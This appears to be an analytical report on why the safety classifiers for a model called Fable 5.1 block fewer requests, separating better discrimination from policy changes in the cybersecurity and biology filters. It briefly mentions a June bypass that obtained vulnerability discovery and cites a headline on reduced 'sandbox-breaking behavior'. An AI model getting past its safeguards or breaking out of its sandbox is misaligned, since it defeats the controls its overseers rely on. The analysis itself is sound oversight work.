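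A filter can block fewer requests for three reasons. It may have become better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. The developer may have raised the threshold, which lets more requests through, both harmless and harmful. Or the developer may have changed the rule to allow something the filter used to block on purpose. The invented numbers below show how better discrimination and a changed rule could together produce a 60% reduction.

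| Type of request | Blocks before | Blocks after | Reason for the change |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Finding vulnerabilities in source code | 40 | 0 | Changed rule |
| Routine debugging | 35 | 15 | Better discrimination |
| Writing attack code | 25 | 25 | None |
| Total | 100 | 40 | |

Two-thirds of this improvement comes from permitting something new. To separate the effects, a developer would have to run the old and new filters on the same requests and label them all under one rule.

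Anthropic describes the 60% reduction once as a fall in false positives and once as a fall in interventions per session. These are different quantities, since an intervention can also stop a harmful request. Anthropic attributes part of the reduction to a new rule in the September change, which lets Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities but still forbids it to write exploits. Much of what the June bypass obtained was vulnerability discovery, so less than three months after the patch, Anthropic was allowing at least some of what the bypass had unlocked.

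The system card has better evidence that the filter improved at telling allowed work from prohibited work. Anthropic took real cybersecurity traffic, had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions, and found that Fable 5.1's filter blocked significantly fewer of them than Fable 5's. The old policy already allowed this work, but Anthropic says the revised policy helped here too, perhaps because a filter that permits bug-hunting no longer has to distinguish it from debugging.

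A higher threshold alone is a less likely explanation, because the new filter still flagged all the harmful examples in Anthropic's coverage test, and an automated attacker had about as much trouble with Fable 5.1 as with Fable 5. The attacker result is more informative, since a perfect score on the coverage test doesn't show how close the filter came to missing an example.

The biology correction also combined a policy change with retraining. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company intentionally blocked almost all biology at launch. It then rewrote the classifier's rules with detailed exemptions for harmless uses, such as interpreting lab results, and retrained the classifier on new data. Much of the reduction therefore came from reversing a deliberate choice. The correction also didn't repair the June patch, which concerned cybersecurity. In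 September, Anthropic described the 85% as a fall in alarms on harmless elementary biology and medical questions, a narrower measure than all biology fallbacks.

Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40% in Fable 5.2, and that Anthropic considers the safeguards as robust as before. If those were the only two categories, an overall fall of 55% would mean that about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity, because $0.75 \times 60 + 0.25 \times 40 = 55$.

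These percentages don't show how many harmless requests the filters still block. A 60% cut would mean 30,000 fewer interventions per million sessions if the cybersecurity filter had intervened in 5% of sessions, but only 600 fewer if it had intervened in 0.1%. The launch figure of under 5% is too imprecise to show which case is closer to the truth, and it includes correct blocks as well as false alarms.

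The baseline is also uncertain. Anthropic measured the September reduction against Fable 5's previous safeguards, which would include the June patch, so part of the 60% may only undo the patch's increase in false positives. The system card says Anthropic expected significantly fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch, before the patch. That suggests a real improvement over the original filter, but without the rates for June 9, June 30 and September 1, outsiders can't work out how much the patch raised the false positive rate or how much of that increase remains.
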